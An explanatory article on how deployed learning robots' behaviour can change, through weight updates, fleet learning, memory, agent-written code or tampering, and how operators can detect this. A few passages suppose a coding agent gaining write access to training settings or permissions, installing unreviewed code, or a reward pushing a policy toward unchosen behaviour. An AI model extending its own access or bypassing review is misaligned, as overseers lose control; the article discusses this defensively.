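# Can a deployed learning robot change its own behaviour, and how can its operator tell?

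## What determines a robot's behaviour, and what counts as a change

For most of their history, industrial robots repeated movements that a programmer had specified point by point. A learning robot instead uses a policy, a trained program that turns what the robot senses and the instruction it is given into movements. The policy is normally a neural network, which is in effect a very long calculation. The numbers inside it that determine the result are called weights, and training sets them from recorded examples. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), a name that dates from 2023. These are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, finds that most of the recent models have between 3 and 7 billion weights.

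The operator, the person or organisation that runs the robot day to day, usually did not build it and cannot work out its behaviour by reading a file of several billion numbers. So when an arm that used to set boxes down gently starts dropping them, the operator cannot easily tell why. Someone may have replaced the software, the policy may have kept learning, or the software may be unchanged since delivery and the rubber on the gripper may have worn smooth.

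A deployed robot can change its own behaviour if a program, on board or on a connected computer, keeps training the policy or writes to a memory that the policy uses. Many robots have no such program, and their policy stays as delivered until someone installs another. Their behaviour can still change because parts wear and people rearrange rooms. An operator can largely tell these causes apart by keeping a record of the installed software, checking that the same software is still running, and repeating the same test tasks at intervals. Explaining why a policy changed is harder and often requires records that only the manufacturer has.

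### From camera image to motor command

Suppose a warehouse arm has a pile of boxes in front of it and is told to put the blue one in the left-hand tray. Researchers usually write the policy as *a* = π_θ(*o*, *l*), the form used in *When Does Language Matter?* (2026). Here *o* is the observation (camera images, often with the joint positions), *l* is the instruction, θ stands for the weights, and *a* is the resulting movement. Several things that shape the movement do not appear in this formula.

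Ordinary program code prepares the images before the network receives them. On the two-armed AgileX robot in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), three cameras record images of 480 by 640 pixels, and the code reorders the colour channels and shrinks each image to 224 by 224. If someone deleted the line that reorders the channels, the blue box would reach the network as a red one, and the arm might well pick the wrong box even though no weights had changed.

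The network then runs the pictures, the joint positions and the instruction through its weights and produces an action chunk, a short series of future movements. The arm carries out the chunk, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports that a chunk typically contains 10 to 50 movements, and that the model π0 produces a new chunk every half second, with at most a tenth of a second of computing. On the AgileX robot, a chunk has 25 movements of 14 numbers each, one number for each of the six joints and the gripper on both arms.

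Those numbers are not yet angles. Engineers squeeze joint positions and movements into a standard range, often −1 to 1, because that makes training more stable, and they convert the output back into physical units at the end, as *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) explains. The conversion depends on statistics from the training data, such as the lowest and highest value each joint took. In the simplest scheme an output *x* becomes

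angle = low + (*x* + 1) / 2 × (high − low).

If a joint ranged from −40° to 40° in the training data, an output of 0.5 means 20°. With the statistics of another robot, whose joint ranged from −90° to 90°, the same output means 45°. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) treats this as a separate safety problem because the arm can make a different movement even when the image, the network's output and the starting position are identical. It argues that these statistics are part of the policy's identity, so a wrong statistics file is more than a configuration bug, and that a check can catch the mismatch before the arm moves.

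The reply seems right for an operator, if only because normalization statistics are easy to overlook. *VLA Foundry* (2026), a framework for training VLAs, keeps them in a separate file next to the training data. *Normalization statistics*, a documentation page for Physical Intelligence's models, tells anyone who retrains one to choose between keeping the old statistics and computing new ones. The choice matters later because new statistics change what a given output means physically, as *FAN* (2026) points out in its discussion of VLAs that continue training.

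The converted chunk passes through more code before it reaches the motors. Settings that an engineer can change in a minute also determine how many steps the robot carries out before starting the next chunk, how fast it moves and how hard it grips. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of arms that packed bags of accessories into boxes at a Siemens factory in Erlangen. The team found it critical to compute the next chunk while the arm was still carrying out the current one. Kadam and Parsa explain that without this overlap, a robot pauses at the end of every chunk. An update that turned the overlap off would therefore make a smoothly moving arm stop and start, even though its weights had not changed.

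Calibration is the set of measured corrections that relate the software's numbers to the physical robot, such as where a joint's zero lies or where a camera sits relative to the arm's base. If the zero of the shoulder joint is two degrees off, every shoulder position is two degrees off as well. Some policies use no camera calibration and go straight from pixels to joint positions. For these policies, the camera's position matters only because the training images were taken from there. Bumping such a camera can spoil the arm's aim without making any stored number wrong.

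The instruction also affects how the robot moves. In the AgileX trials, all six tasks used the same four objects in the same arrangement, so only the instruction distinguished one task from another. Some systems add text that an operator may never see. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that folds laundry and makes espresso, and in service it always receives the extra text "Advantage: positive". During training, that text was attached to movements that a second network had scored above a threshold and to corrections by human experts.

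Most VLAs work only from the current moment, according to Kadam and Parsa, though some keep selected camera frames as memory for tasks that need several minutes of recall. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) describes a system that takes one sentence from a person watching the robot fail and turns it into a small correction, which it adds to the policy's movements and reuses in later runs. The weights don't change, so an operator who checked only the weights would miss the change in behaviour.

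The safety controller applies its limits before a command takes effect. It is usually a separate unit that caps speed and force regardless of the policy's output, and stops the arm when, for example, someone opens the door of the work area. To an observer, a lower speed cap in the safety controller looks like a slower policy.

The remaining factors are the robot's body and its surroundings. The Siemens team printed special fingertips for handling plastic bags, mounted light panels and built fixtures to hold the box and the bin in place. A chipped fingertip or a failed lamp can change the result, just as a new file can.

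The robot's stored content is everything in this chain that a computer stores (code, weights, statistics, settings, calibration, saved instructions, memory). It need not be inside the robot. Kadam and Parsa found that larger VLAs for navigation usually run on a remote machine over a network, and that Google's Gemini Robotics runs partly in a data centre and partly on the robot.

### Frozen policies and policies still in training

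Training typically begins with a person steering the arm through the task by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. The training program then feeds the recorded images to the network, compares the network's movements with the person's, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the difference. Zhu and colleagues recorded 2,535 attempts, about ten hours in all, and their last training run adjusted the weights 60,000 times, using 128 examples each time. They started from π0.5, a general model that had already been trained for much longer, so their training was fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing network for a narrower job.

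A policy is frozen when training no longer changes its weights, but it can still behave unexpectedly. Many VLAs start each calculation from random noise, so the same image can lead to slightly different movements. And an arm that fails on a new kind of shiny parcel may be handling it the same way it would have on its first day.

In continual learning, training continues after deployment, one batch of experience or one task at a time. In fleet learning, many robots send their experience to a central computer, which sends a new policy back to all of them. The model of Amin and colleagues learns from its own attempts in rounds. The robots collect a batch of experience, powerful computers retrain the model, and the robots receive the result. One round took about 200 processor-hours on average. The weights don't change between rounds, so a company can truthfully advertise a robot that learns from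 experience even though its policy is frozen until the next update. Each round restarts from the original pre-trained model rather than the latest version, which the team found useful "for avoiding drift over multiple iterations".

Some retraining can be done without a data centre. A lighter kind of fine-tuning was enough for the Siemens team's early rounds, and it fitted on the graphics card of the industrial PC that also ran the arms.

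### Two questions and five cases

Most changes in behaviour can be sorted by whether the stored content changed and, if it did, whether a responsible person decided on that change. "Responsible" here means having authority over the robot, at the manufacturer or at the operator, which excludes an intruder who deliberately changes the content.

| Case | Did stored content change? | Did a responsible person decide on it? | Term |
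|---|---|---|---|
| An update works as meant | Yes | Yes | Designed update |
| An update has a side effect | Yes | Yes for the update, no for the side effect | Designed update |
| Someone tampers with the robot | Yes | No | Unintended reprogramming |
| Learning moves the policy step by step in a direction nobody chose | Yes | Perhaps for the learning, no for where it led | Drift, and also unintended reprogramming |
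| The gripper wears under unchanged software | No | No | Drift |

A designed update is a change to software, weights or settings that a responsible person decided on and recorded. Most are routine. In November 2026, for example, the Chinese company Noetix Robotics sent its Bumi humanoid robot a new software version, V3.2.0, over the air. Gasgoo's *Noetix Robotics Rolls Out OTA V3.2.0 Update for Bumi Robot* (2026) lists five changes. Owners can play programmes from the audio service Ximalaya by voice command, and Bumi can dance to background music. Users can turn voice responses on or off in the phone app, for classrooms and exhibitions. They can also program movements in the cloud for several robots at once. When the battery falls below 5%, the robot starts to put itself into storage.

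A teacher who missed the announcement could easily misread these designed behaviours. Bumi might answer questions on Friday but ignore them on Monday because a colleague has used the new switch. That afternoon, it might stop what it is doing and begin a storage routine that nobody in the room has seen before. The list describes functions rather than files, so an owner who reads it cannot tell whether the same download also replaced the weights that control Bumi's walking.

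Side effects are common even when a team is careful. When Amin and colleagues retrained their model on box assembly, the first round raised the share of boxes it completed properly but lowered the number it finished per hour. The second round more than made up the loss. If they had shipped the first version to a warehouse, it would have counted as a designed update even though it slowed the line, because the second question is about the change to the content, not each of its consequences.

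Tampering can be as small as swapping one statistics file, which redirects an arm without changing any weights, as in the example of the 20° and 45° joint. A technician could make the same swap by mistake. Both count as unintended reprogramming, which is a change to software, weights, settings or memory that no responsible person decided on.

A change caused by learning can be both drift and unintended reprogramming. For example, if the warehouse arm keeps training with a reward for speed and for boxes that end up in the tray, it may come to set boxes down harder over some weeks, because the reward doesn't depend on how hard a box lands. A manager approved the learning, but nobody decided on the harder landings. They are drift, which is a gradual change in behaviour that nobody decided on. They are also unintended reprogramming, which concerns stored content, because the weights have changed.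 A change caused by a worn gripper is only drift, because the stored content stays the same.

The table omits decisions that don't change the stored content, such as a technician's decision to fit new fingertips. Such a change rarely puzzles anyone at the time, but it can be quite confusing three months later if nobody recorded it.

### What "the robot reprogrammed itself" leaves out

An operator who finds an arm behaving oddly may well report that the robot reprogrammed itself, but the phrase is misleading because, from the shop floor, it seems to fit all five cases. The manufacturer reprograms the robot in an overnight update, and an intruder does so when tampering with it. A worn gripper changes the robot's behaviour without any reprogramming. The phrase comes closest to the truth when a training program on board rewrites the weights, but even then people wrote that program, chose the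 reward and switched it on.

The wording matters because different causes of changed behaviour need different remedies. Restoring the previous version should fix a bad update, but it does nothing for worn rubber, and after an intrusion it doesn't stop the intruder from getting in the same way again. After harmful learning, it helps only until the robot learns the same thing again from the same data.

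The operator and manufacturer also have different evidence. The operator can watch the arm, count dropped boxes, feel the gripper pads, and find out who moved a lamp or had a key to the work area. Much of this information never reaches the manufacturer. Zhu and colleagues traced a large share of their failures to cameras with a poor view of the objects, a problem that is far easier to notice when standing beside the arms. The manufacturer has the training data, the version history and perhaps reports from hundreds of similar robots. If the policy runs on the manufacturer's servers, the operator may have only a version number in an app, not the weights. If the gripper is worn, a support engineer can correctly report that every file is in order while the operator correctly reports that the robot is dropping boxes.

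## How a deployed robot can change itself, and how to check whether yours can

When an operator and a support engineer disagree about a robot's behaviour, it helps to know first which parts of the robot can change without anyone installing an update. "It learns" can mean that a drone corrects for a gust of wind, or that a data centre replaces the weights of a whole fleet many times in one afternoon.

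The table orders six routes by depth. A shallow change affects the next few seconds of movement, while a deep one can affect every later change because it alters the learning program or the permissions that control who may alter that program.

| Route | What changes | Who or what writes it | Does it survive a restart? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary internal state | A short summary of recent motion, in working memory | The running policy | No, but it can rebuild in seconds | Research, including flights with real drones |
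| Stored memory, maps and preferences | Files or database entries | The robot's software, and users through an app | Yes | Ordinary use |
| Weight updates on the robot | Some or all of the weights | A training program on or beside the robot | Only if the program saves them | Research and pilot use |
| Fleet learning | Weights on a central computer, then on every robot | The central training program | Yes, or a newer version replaces them | Research on fleets of up to 96 robots |
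| New code or skills from a language-model agent | Program files | The agent, if it has permission | Yes | Research; one manufacturer has announced a system |
| Changes to the learning procedure or access rights | Rewards, training settings, permissions | Engineers, or an agent with the necessary rights | Yes | Routine for engineers; no known case of a robot in service doing it alone |

### Temporary internal state

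A controller for quadrotors (small drones with four rotors) described in June 2026 adapts to wind without changing any weights in flight. A small network condenses the most recent commands, and the motion that followed them, into a short list of numbers, *z*. The policy receives *z* as an extra input, so the formula from the previous section becomes *a* = π_θ(*o*, *z*). If the drone keeps sliding to the left when its commands should hold it still, *z* shifts towards values that went with a wind from the right during training, and the policy tilts the drone against the wind. The weights θ remain the same as before take-off.

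This works because the policy has already been trained in many kinds of wind. The researchers first built a model of the drone's motion from real flights, using ordinary physics equations and a neural network that corrects for what the equations leave out. They then trained the policy in simulation under many different values of *z*. In real flight the drone only has to identify a familiar condition, which took about one second when a disturbance came back. A method that refits the correction network during flight took about five times as long. Under large disturbances, the new controller's hovering error was 65.7% lower than that of the best earlier adaptation methods, and its path-following error was 53.3% lower. It will probably do less well in conditions unlike any in its training.

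An arm that adapts to a heavy load can work in the same way. No stored file changes, so comparing files won't show the adaptation. A restart clears *z*, but if the wind is still blowing or the load is still hanging from the gripper, *z* returns to the same values almost at once. Because the behaviour seems to survive the restart, the operator may wrongly conclude that the robot has stored it.

### Stored memory, maps and preferences

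A robot can change its later behaviour by saving information, without changing its weights. A robot vacuum cleaner saves a map of the flat and a list of rooms to avoid. A delivery robot may remember that a corridor was blocked, and a household robot may remember which shelf the mugs belong on. The system described in the previous section, which turns one sentence from an onlooker into a lasting correction, also works this way.

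People often change a robot's stored content without thinking of it as programming. A child does this by dragging a no-go zone across the kitchen in an app, and a night-shift worker does it by telling the robot to skip an aisle. These entries are easier to inspect than weights, since an app can show a map or a list of preferences and let the user delete one line. Free text is harder to judge. If the software adds saved notes to the instruction that a VLA receives, a harmless-looking note can affect movements unrelated to its subject, because the network processes the whole text together.

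The owner's online account may also store these entries, so a replacement robot straight from the factory can behave like the old one as soon as someone logs in.

### Weight updates on the robot

A robot can also train its own policy, using a computer on board or beside the work cell. Retraining an entire VLA is demanding, so a common shortcut is to freeze the large network and train a much smaller one. The small network outputs a correction Δ*a* to the large network's action *a*, and the robot carries out *a* + Δ*a*.

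*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used a method of this type, called RLT, for comparison. RLT learned on one robot from success or failure at the end of each attempt and from human corrections along the way. On a task that involved plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone, it raised the success rate from 60.0% to 75.8%. Across all five tasks in the study, the average rose only from 81.0% to about 85%. The researchers measured success rates on two other robots of the same model, so the figures may understate how much the robot that learned had improved. An operator who compared only the VLA's file before and after RLT training would find no change, because everything RLT learned is in the small network.

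AgiBot, a Chinese robot manufacturer, has brought on-site learning into a factory through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward for good outcomes. TechIntelPro's *AgiBot Deploys Real-World Reinforcement Learning in Production* (2025) reports that it was used on a pilot production line with Longcheer Technology in November 2025 and calls this the first industrial use of its kind. AgiBot claims, according to The Robot Report, that robots there learn a new skill within tens of minutes and maintain their performance afterwards. If they do learn that quickly, a robot's weights can change substantially between the start of a shift and the first break. The factory therefore needs to know whether training stops once the skill works or continues during production.

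New weights are first held in working memory and are lost in a power cut unless the training program has saved a copy, called a checkpoint. If the program saves once an hour, a power cut can erase up to an hour of learning, and the robot goes back to behaving as it did at the last checkpoint.

### Fleet learning, step by step

In fleet learning, a robot can change because of what happened to another robot. The clearest published example is the system in AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), which ran on 16 two-armed robots that shared one policy. Four restocked shelves, freezers and coolers in a mock grocery, three made tea, three juiced fruit, three mixed cocktails and three packed shoes.

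Before the robots started, AgiBot's researchers trained the policy on 652.5 hours of recordings. About half were demonstrations by people. The rest were earlier attempts by robots, good and bad, and sessions in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. Then the shared learning began:

1. Each robot attempts its task with the policy it currently has. If the attempt is going wrong, a person can take over and steer, and the recording keeps that person's movements.
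2. At the end, the attempt earns a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. The robot uploads the recording, which in a typical case reaches the central training program 41 seconds later.
3. The central program trains on batches that mix old and new recordings about half and half.
4. After every 50 training steps it broadcasts the new policy. A robot typically receives it within 38 seconds and loads it between two attempts.

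A single 1 or 0 after several minutes of tea-making says little about which of the many movements mattered. The central program therefore also trains a critic, a network that estimates how likely a movement is to lead to success. The critic's target for a chunk of 30 movements is

*y* = *r* + γ³⁰ × *q*.

Here *r* is the reward earned during the chunk, which is 0 until the attempt succeeds. The factor γ is 0.9999, so γ³⁰ is about 0.997, which makes later success count slightly less than sooner success. The last term, *q*, is a score for the robot's situation after the chunk. Credit for a well-served cup thus passes back, chunk by chunk, to the grasp that made it possible.

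The choice of *q* makes the system more or less optimistic. The program takes a high percentile of the scores that recorded movements received in similar situations. During online learning, that percentile is 90 minus 30 times a measure of the scores' spread, which ranges from 0 to 1. When the scores agree closely, the program uses nearly the 90th percentile. When they are more mixed, its estimate is more cautious, and a spread of 0.5 lowers the percentile to the 75th.

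#### What stays fixed

AgiBot's system retrains only part of the policy during a session. The vision-language backbone, the large part of the network that processes the images and the instruction, stays frozen. Training changes only the action expert, a smaller network that turns the backbone's output into movements. It has about 300 million weights, roughly a tenth of the policy. The robot can still come to pick a different object, because the action expert determines what the arms do with the backbone's output.

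A second fixed element is the reference policy, a copy of the policy saved after it learned to imitate human demonstrations and before any trial-and-error training. For each training example, the program has the reference policy generate a movement, uses the critic to calculate which small adjustment would raise the score, and trains the action expert in that direction. The goal is a policy that matches the reference policy except that high-scoring movements are more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If training achieved this exactly, the robot would never make a movement that the reference policy would never make. This ties the policy to human examples but does not make it safe, and the system's developers list the lack of any explicit model of safety among its limitations. A movement that people demonstrated only occasionally, such as setting a cup down hard, could still become the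 usual one if it saves time or correlates with success.

#### What four hours of learning changed

Each online method ran for four hours on the 16 robots, producing about 60 hours of experience. The comparison methods were plain imitation of human demonstrations, imitation with added human corrections (HG-DAgger), and RECAP, the method Amin and colleagues used for their laundry and espresso robots.

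| Policy | Four grocery tasks | Four long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, before the online session | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, after it | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The last two rows matter most to an operator because they show the same system before and after one session. Scores on the grocery tasks were already near the maximum and barely changed. On the long tasks, the score rose from 0.79 to 0.91 in an afternoon. The finished policy also took about 24 seconds less per long task than the imitation policy.

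Human judges scored the long tasks step by step, giving half a point for a step that was slightly flawed or needed a second try, so the 0.95 is not the share of attempts that succeeded. For example, a six-step tea-making attempt with five perfect steps and one repeated step scores 0.92. The comparison with RECAP also depends on AgiBot's own adaptation of that method, which used one policy for eight tasks, while Amin and colleagues trained a separate specialist policy for each task.

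A session produced one version of the policy for every 50 training steps, so 1,000 steps would give 20 versions and 5,000 would give 100. AgiBot doesn't report the total number of steps, but the number of attempts limits how many versions a single robot can have used. In a longer run of eight hours, the 16 robots completed 1,604 attempts, or about 100 each. At that pace, a robot finishes about 50 attempts in four hours. It loads a new policy only between attempts, so it cannot have run many more than 50 versions. Even five versions would be too many for anyone to test by hand during the session.

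### The same learning at other speeds

In AgiBot's earlier fleet system, described in *SOP* (2026), robots wait until an attempt ends before changing policy, so that each recording shows the work of only one policy. Because the robots store finished attempts locally and upload them in the background, the system tolerates short network failures.

In one *SOP* experiment, three hours of learning on the job raised a policy's success rate from 0.571 to 0.800. Another 80 hours of human demonstrations, added in the conventional way, had raised it only from 0.576 to 0.612. Learning on the job is faster because it concentrates on the mistakes the robot actually makes. A working day can therefore change a robot's behaviour more than a long programme of data collection.

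The RECAP robots of Amin and colleagues are easier to keep track of, because their policy doesn't change between rounds of retraining. That gives the operator time to test each version and compare it with the previous one. One such policy made espresso for 13 hours without a break. The robots learn somewhat more slowly this way, since they keep repeating a mistake until the next round.

The learning method alone does not determine when a robot's weights are updated. *SOP* ran RECAP with continuous updates in its own system, without changing the method. So if a manufacturer says "our robots use RECAP", the operator still doesn't know whether the weights can change during a shift.

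#### Ninety-six robots and a policy in the cloud

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, from October 2026, scaled a fleet to 96 robots with less human help. After an initial phase of demonstrations and corrections, people no longer steered the robots. They reset the scene after each attempt and marked the attempt as a success or a failure, and the policy learned by imitating the robots' own successes.

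The training program used failed attempts to choose which successful movements the policy practised most, but it never trained the policy to copy the failed movements. For each failure, it took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt and found the ten most similar moments in successful attempts by all the robots. It extended these segments by a second on each side and used them more often in training. If one robot kept jamming the lid of a phone box, for example, the policy would get more practice on the lid movements of robots that had closed it.

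The researchers tested the results on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 120 attempts per task. Across five tasks, average success rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. For packing a phone and its accessories into a box, a fleet of 96 raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%, while a fleet of 16 raised it to only 86.7%. With eight robots, the policy ended up worse than it had started on two of the tasks. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data, and the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having more robots and how much from having more data.

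In about seven hours of training on one day, the 96 robots completed 9,834 attempts, with individual robots completing between 45 and 222. Some part of the fleet broke down every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots kept working, and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. Because the robots work independently, two doing the same task side by side may be running different versions of the policy. If only one of them drops a phone, the cause may be its policy version, but someone who assumes that all the robots run the same version will look for a fault in the gripper instead.

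The policy also ran elsewhere, on six servers. Each robot sent them its camera images over a fast link, and they calculated the next movements and sent them back. Every reply included the number of the policy version that had produced it. The computers at the robots' site stored little more than the attempt in progress. In this arrangement, the version numbers are the only trace of a policy change on the operator's side, and they are useful only if someone saves them.

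### New code from a language-model agent

Training adjusts numbers, called weights, within a program that people wrote. A language-model agent, which is a language model that can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks, could write the program's code. For example, it might add a skill called "open drawer" that calls the existing policy with a new instruction and a higher speed. The robot would then behave differently even though its weights had not changed. Researchers have used language models to write short robot programs since about 2022.

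The best-known plan to go further comes from Unitree Robotics, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, presented a "self-evolving" system in Beijing in August 2026. AI models would search research papers, write control code, test it in simulation and then install it on physical robots, according to China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026). AI systems and human engineers would judge the results and give feedback for the next attempt.

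The reports differ on how much people would still do. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* describes robots that improve without input from engineers. Wang's own statements are more modest. In August, engineers were still among the judges, and in October Wang expected AI to take over much of the planning and debugging, reducing the need for people, according to *Китайские инженеры привьют роботам саморазвитие* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Российская газета.

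In late October 2026, Unitree was still developing the system. In August, Wang said the company was holding back from large-scale deployment of its robots in general because they could not yet compete with people across a wide range of tasks. A buyer should treat self-evolution as a plan until Unitree shows it running on robots in service.

The plan could succeed without any customer's robot rewriting its own code. Wang described a faster way for the manufacturer to develop software. If an engineer reviews the new code and releases it, the customer gets a designed update, even if an agent wrote it. If an agent instead installs code on a working robot without review, someone has decided to let the agent write programs, but nobody has decided on that particular program. Similarly, a manager who approves learning has not approved everything the robot learns.

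### Changes to the learning procedure or access rights

The deepest changes alter how the robot will learn from now on, and a small one can matter more than a large change to the weights. In the 96-robot study, the researchers varied the settings of the training program on a fleet of 16 robots that packed phones. The robots succeeded in 86.7% of attempts when they received a new policy every 500 training steps. They succeeded in 75.0% when they received one every 100 steps, perhaps because too little experience accumulated under each version. An interval of 1,500 steps gave 80.0%, but with 120 attempts per setting, the difference from 86.7% could be chance. Switching off the search for successes that resembled recent failures lowered the success rate to 64.2%.

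People made all those edits. A robot could make them only if some program in its system had permission to write to the training settings. A coding agent could get that permission by accident if someone gave it the same access as the engineer it assists. Unitree's planned loop is meant to speed up robot algorithm development, so it may well reach this level inside the company.

A change to a robot's access rights goes deeper still. A robot's account on the fleet server might allow it only to upload recordings and download approved policies. If it could also publish policies, that robot, or anyone who had broken into it, could change all the others. A program that can extend its own permissions could also get around every other restriction on it. The list of permissions therefore belongs on a machine that neither the robot nor any agent working on it can write to.

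### Checks an operator can make

Five checks show most of what a particular robot can do to change itself, and none needs access to the training code. The order matters because the later checks interrupt work or erase data. The operator should agree the last three with the manufacturer and run them with the arm parked and the gripper empty.

**Asking the manufacturer what can change.** An operator can ask the manufacturer for a list of everything that can change between two updates, whether it is on the robot, a nearby computer or the manufacturer's servers. For each item, the manufacturer should name the programs and accounts that can write to it and explain how to turn off that access. General questions tend to get general answers, so it helps to ask where the policy runs while the robot works, whether the weights can change without a new version number, and whether other customers' robots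 contribute to its training. The answers will describe the system as designed, so they won't include a test account that a developer forgot to close or anything an intruder has added.

**Comparing file hashes** shows which of the robot's stored files changed during a shift. A hash is a short string computed from a file that, for practical purposes, changes whenever any bit of the file changes. The operator, or a technician with access, computes one for each file before work starts and again when it ends. Log files always differ and can be left out. A new hash on a map is expected. A new hash on the weights, with no update scheduled, means that a program or a person has replaced or retrained them, but the hash doesn't show which. It also doesn't show how much the behaviour has changed, because altering one weight changes the hash as completely as altering all of them. The weights may also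 have changed more than once between the two readings, and a robot in AgiBot's fleet might have gone through dozens of versions.

Identical hashes are good evidence that nothing on that disk has changed. They don't cover files that the manufacturer has locked or anything that exists only in working memory, such as the drone's wind estimate or weights that a training program has not saved yet. Most importantly, they don't cover a policy that runs in the cloud. In a setup like the 96-robot study's, the robot's files could stay identical from morning to evening while its success rate rose by several points.

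**Disconnecting the network** fills part of that gap. If the robot stops within a second or two, it probably gets its movements from a remote computer. Some robots stop because they cannot reach a licence server, and the manufacturer can tell the operator which is the case. If the robot keeps moving, it has a policy on board. That policy may be a simpler one that takes over when the connection fails, so the operator should also check whether the robot moves differently. Unplugging a cable is not always enough, because a mobile robot may also have Wi-Fi and a SIM card.

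A robot that keeps working offline may still be part of a fleet learning system. Robots in a system like *SOP* work through a short interruption, save their recordings and catch up later. To check for this, the operator can compute the hashes just before reconnecting, then again after some minutes and at least one completed task. If the weights changed only after the connection returned, the new version came from outside. If they changed while the robot was offline, a program on the robot or on the local network is training it. A short test can miss new policies that a manufacturer sends out only once a month.

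**Restarting the robot** empties its working memory. If strange behaviour disappears and stays away, the likely causes are a temporary state or weights that no program had saved. Heat may also be the cause, since motors cool down while the robot is off. A second restart with only a short break can help distinguish heat from the other causes. If the behaviour persists, the cause may be the stored content, the body, the surroundings, or a temporary state that has formed again because the load or the floor is the same. Taking the load off the arm before switching the robot back on prevents the load from recreating that state.

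A restart can also change a robot's behaviour. Many computers install waiting updates when they start, and in the 96-robot study a restarted server loaded the current policy before resuming work. A robot that behaves differently after a restart may therefore be running a new version, even if the operator thinks it has gone back to an old one. Comparing hashes from before and after the restart shows whether files on the robot have changed. For a policy in the cloud, the operator needs the version number.

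**A factory reset** should come last because it destroys evidence, so someone should first copy whatever data the robot allows. A reset normally deletes maps, preferences and saved corrections. Whether it also deletes learned weights varies, and "factory settings" can mean either the version on the day of delivery or the newest one, so both are worth asking about beforehand. If the behaviour goes away, the cause was probably something the reset deleted. If it stays, the cause is more likely to be worn parts, changed surroundings or software that the reset doesn't touch.

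The operator learns more from the reset if the robot stays offline at first. They repeat the task offline, then reconnect the robot, log in to the usual account and repeat the task. If the behaviour is absent offline but returns within minutes of logging in, it comes from the account or the manufacturer's servers, and resetting the robot will not remove it.

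## What further learning improves and what it damages

A few hours of further training can make a robot much better at the job it is practising, but can also erase its ability to do a job it did well the day before. This loss of existing skills when a network is trained on new ones is called catastrophic forgetting. *SAMBAR* (Shrivastava, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a household robot that does laundry and washes dishes. After its owner trains it on a few demonstrations of cleaning an aquarium, it masters that task but can no longer wash dishes. An owner who tests only the new skill won't notice the loss.

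### Why a new task can overwrite an old one

A typical policy uses the same weights to produce the movements for laundry, dishes and aquarium work. Fine-tuning on aquarium recordings adjusts those weights to reduce errors on those recordings, but the calculation doesn't include mistakes in the other tasks, such as breaking a plate.

The damage depends on which weights move. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, use a standard approximation for a network that has already learned the old task well. In simplified form it is

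rise in old error ≈ ½ × (*f*₁Δ₁² + *f*₂Δ₂² + …).

Here Δ₁ is the change in the first weight, and *f*₁ measures how sensitive the old task is to that weight. If *f*₁ is 10, a change of 0.2 raises the error on the old task by 0.2. If *f*₁ is 0.1, the same change raises it by only 0.002. New training therefore does little harm to the old task if it mostly changes weights that the task barely depends on.

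Large networks seem to have more of these weights to spare. Hu and colleagues measured how sensitive the old tasks were to the changes a new task required, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.02 in a VLA with 7 billion weights and 0.16 in a network with 12 million.

In *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show how further training can damage a VLA's attention on a task it has already learned. After the first task, the network drew mostly on the parts of the image that mattered, such as the cup it had to grasp and the area around the gripper. When they showed it the first task again after training it on the next one, its attention had spread to the background.

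### Backward transfer

Researchers measure forgetting by testing every old task again after each new one. Let *c*(*j*, *k*) be the score on task *j* after training has reached task *k*. Backward transfer is the average change in the old scores:

BWT = 1 / (*k* − 1) × Σ [*c*(*j*, *k*) − *c*(*j*, *j*)], with *j* running from 1 to *k* − 1.

Suppose a robot learns three tasks in this order:

| Task | Score right after learning it | Score after all three |
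|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 90 | 40 |
| Hang a cup | 80 | 70 |
| Press a button | 95 | 95 |

The old scores changed by −50 and −10, so backward transfer, the average of those changes, is −30. The average excludes the button task because no training followed that task. A positive value means that later training improved the earlier skills. A robot that never learned to stack bowls properly could also have a final average of 68, so researchers report both numbers.

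### Ten tasks on real arms

The most direct evidence comes from *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (May 2026), by Zhu, Hong and colleagues, a different team from the one at Siemens. They recorded 4,000 demonstrations on a pair of six-jointed arms. Five tasks used one arm and had 500 demonstrations each: stacking bowls, hanging a cup on a rack, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. The other five used both arms, for example to fold a T-shirt or put bread in a pot, and had 300 demonstrations each.

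The team started from π0.5, the general model the Siemens team also used, and trained all 2.7 billion of its weights. The scores give partial credit for each completed step, and 100 means the robot completed every step without a penalty.

| Training | One arm: final average | One arm: BWT | Two arms: final average | Two arms: BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 86.9 | n/a | 88.0 | n/a |
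| One policy, all tasks mixed | 82.6 | n/a | 83.2 | n/a |
| One policy, tasks in sequence | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| The same sequence with replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |

After plain sequential training on the one-arm tasks, the policy scored 20 on stacking bowls, 0 on hanging the cup, 20 on the button and 32 on the towel. It scored 85 on pushing the box, the task it had learned last. The backward transfer of −81 implies that the policy averaged about 99 on the first four tasks right after learning each one, and that later training caused the drop.

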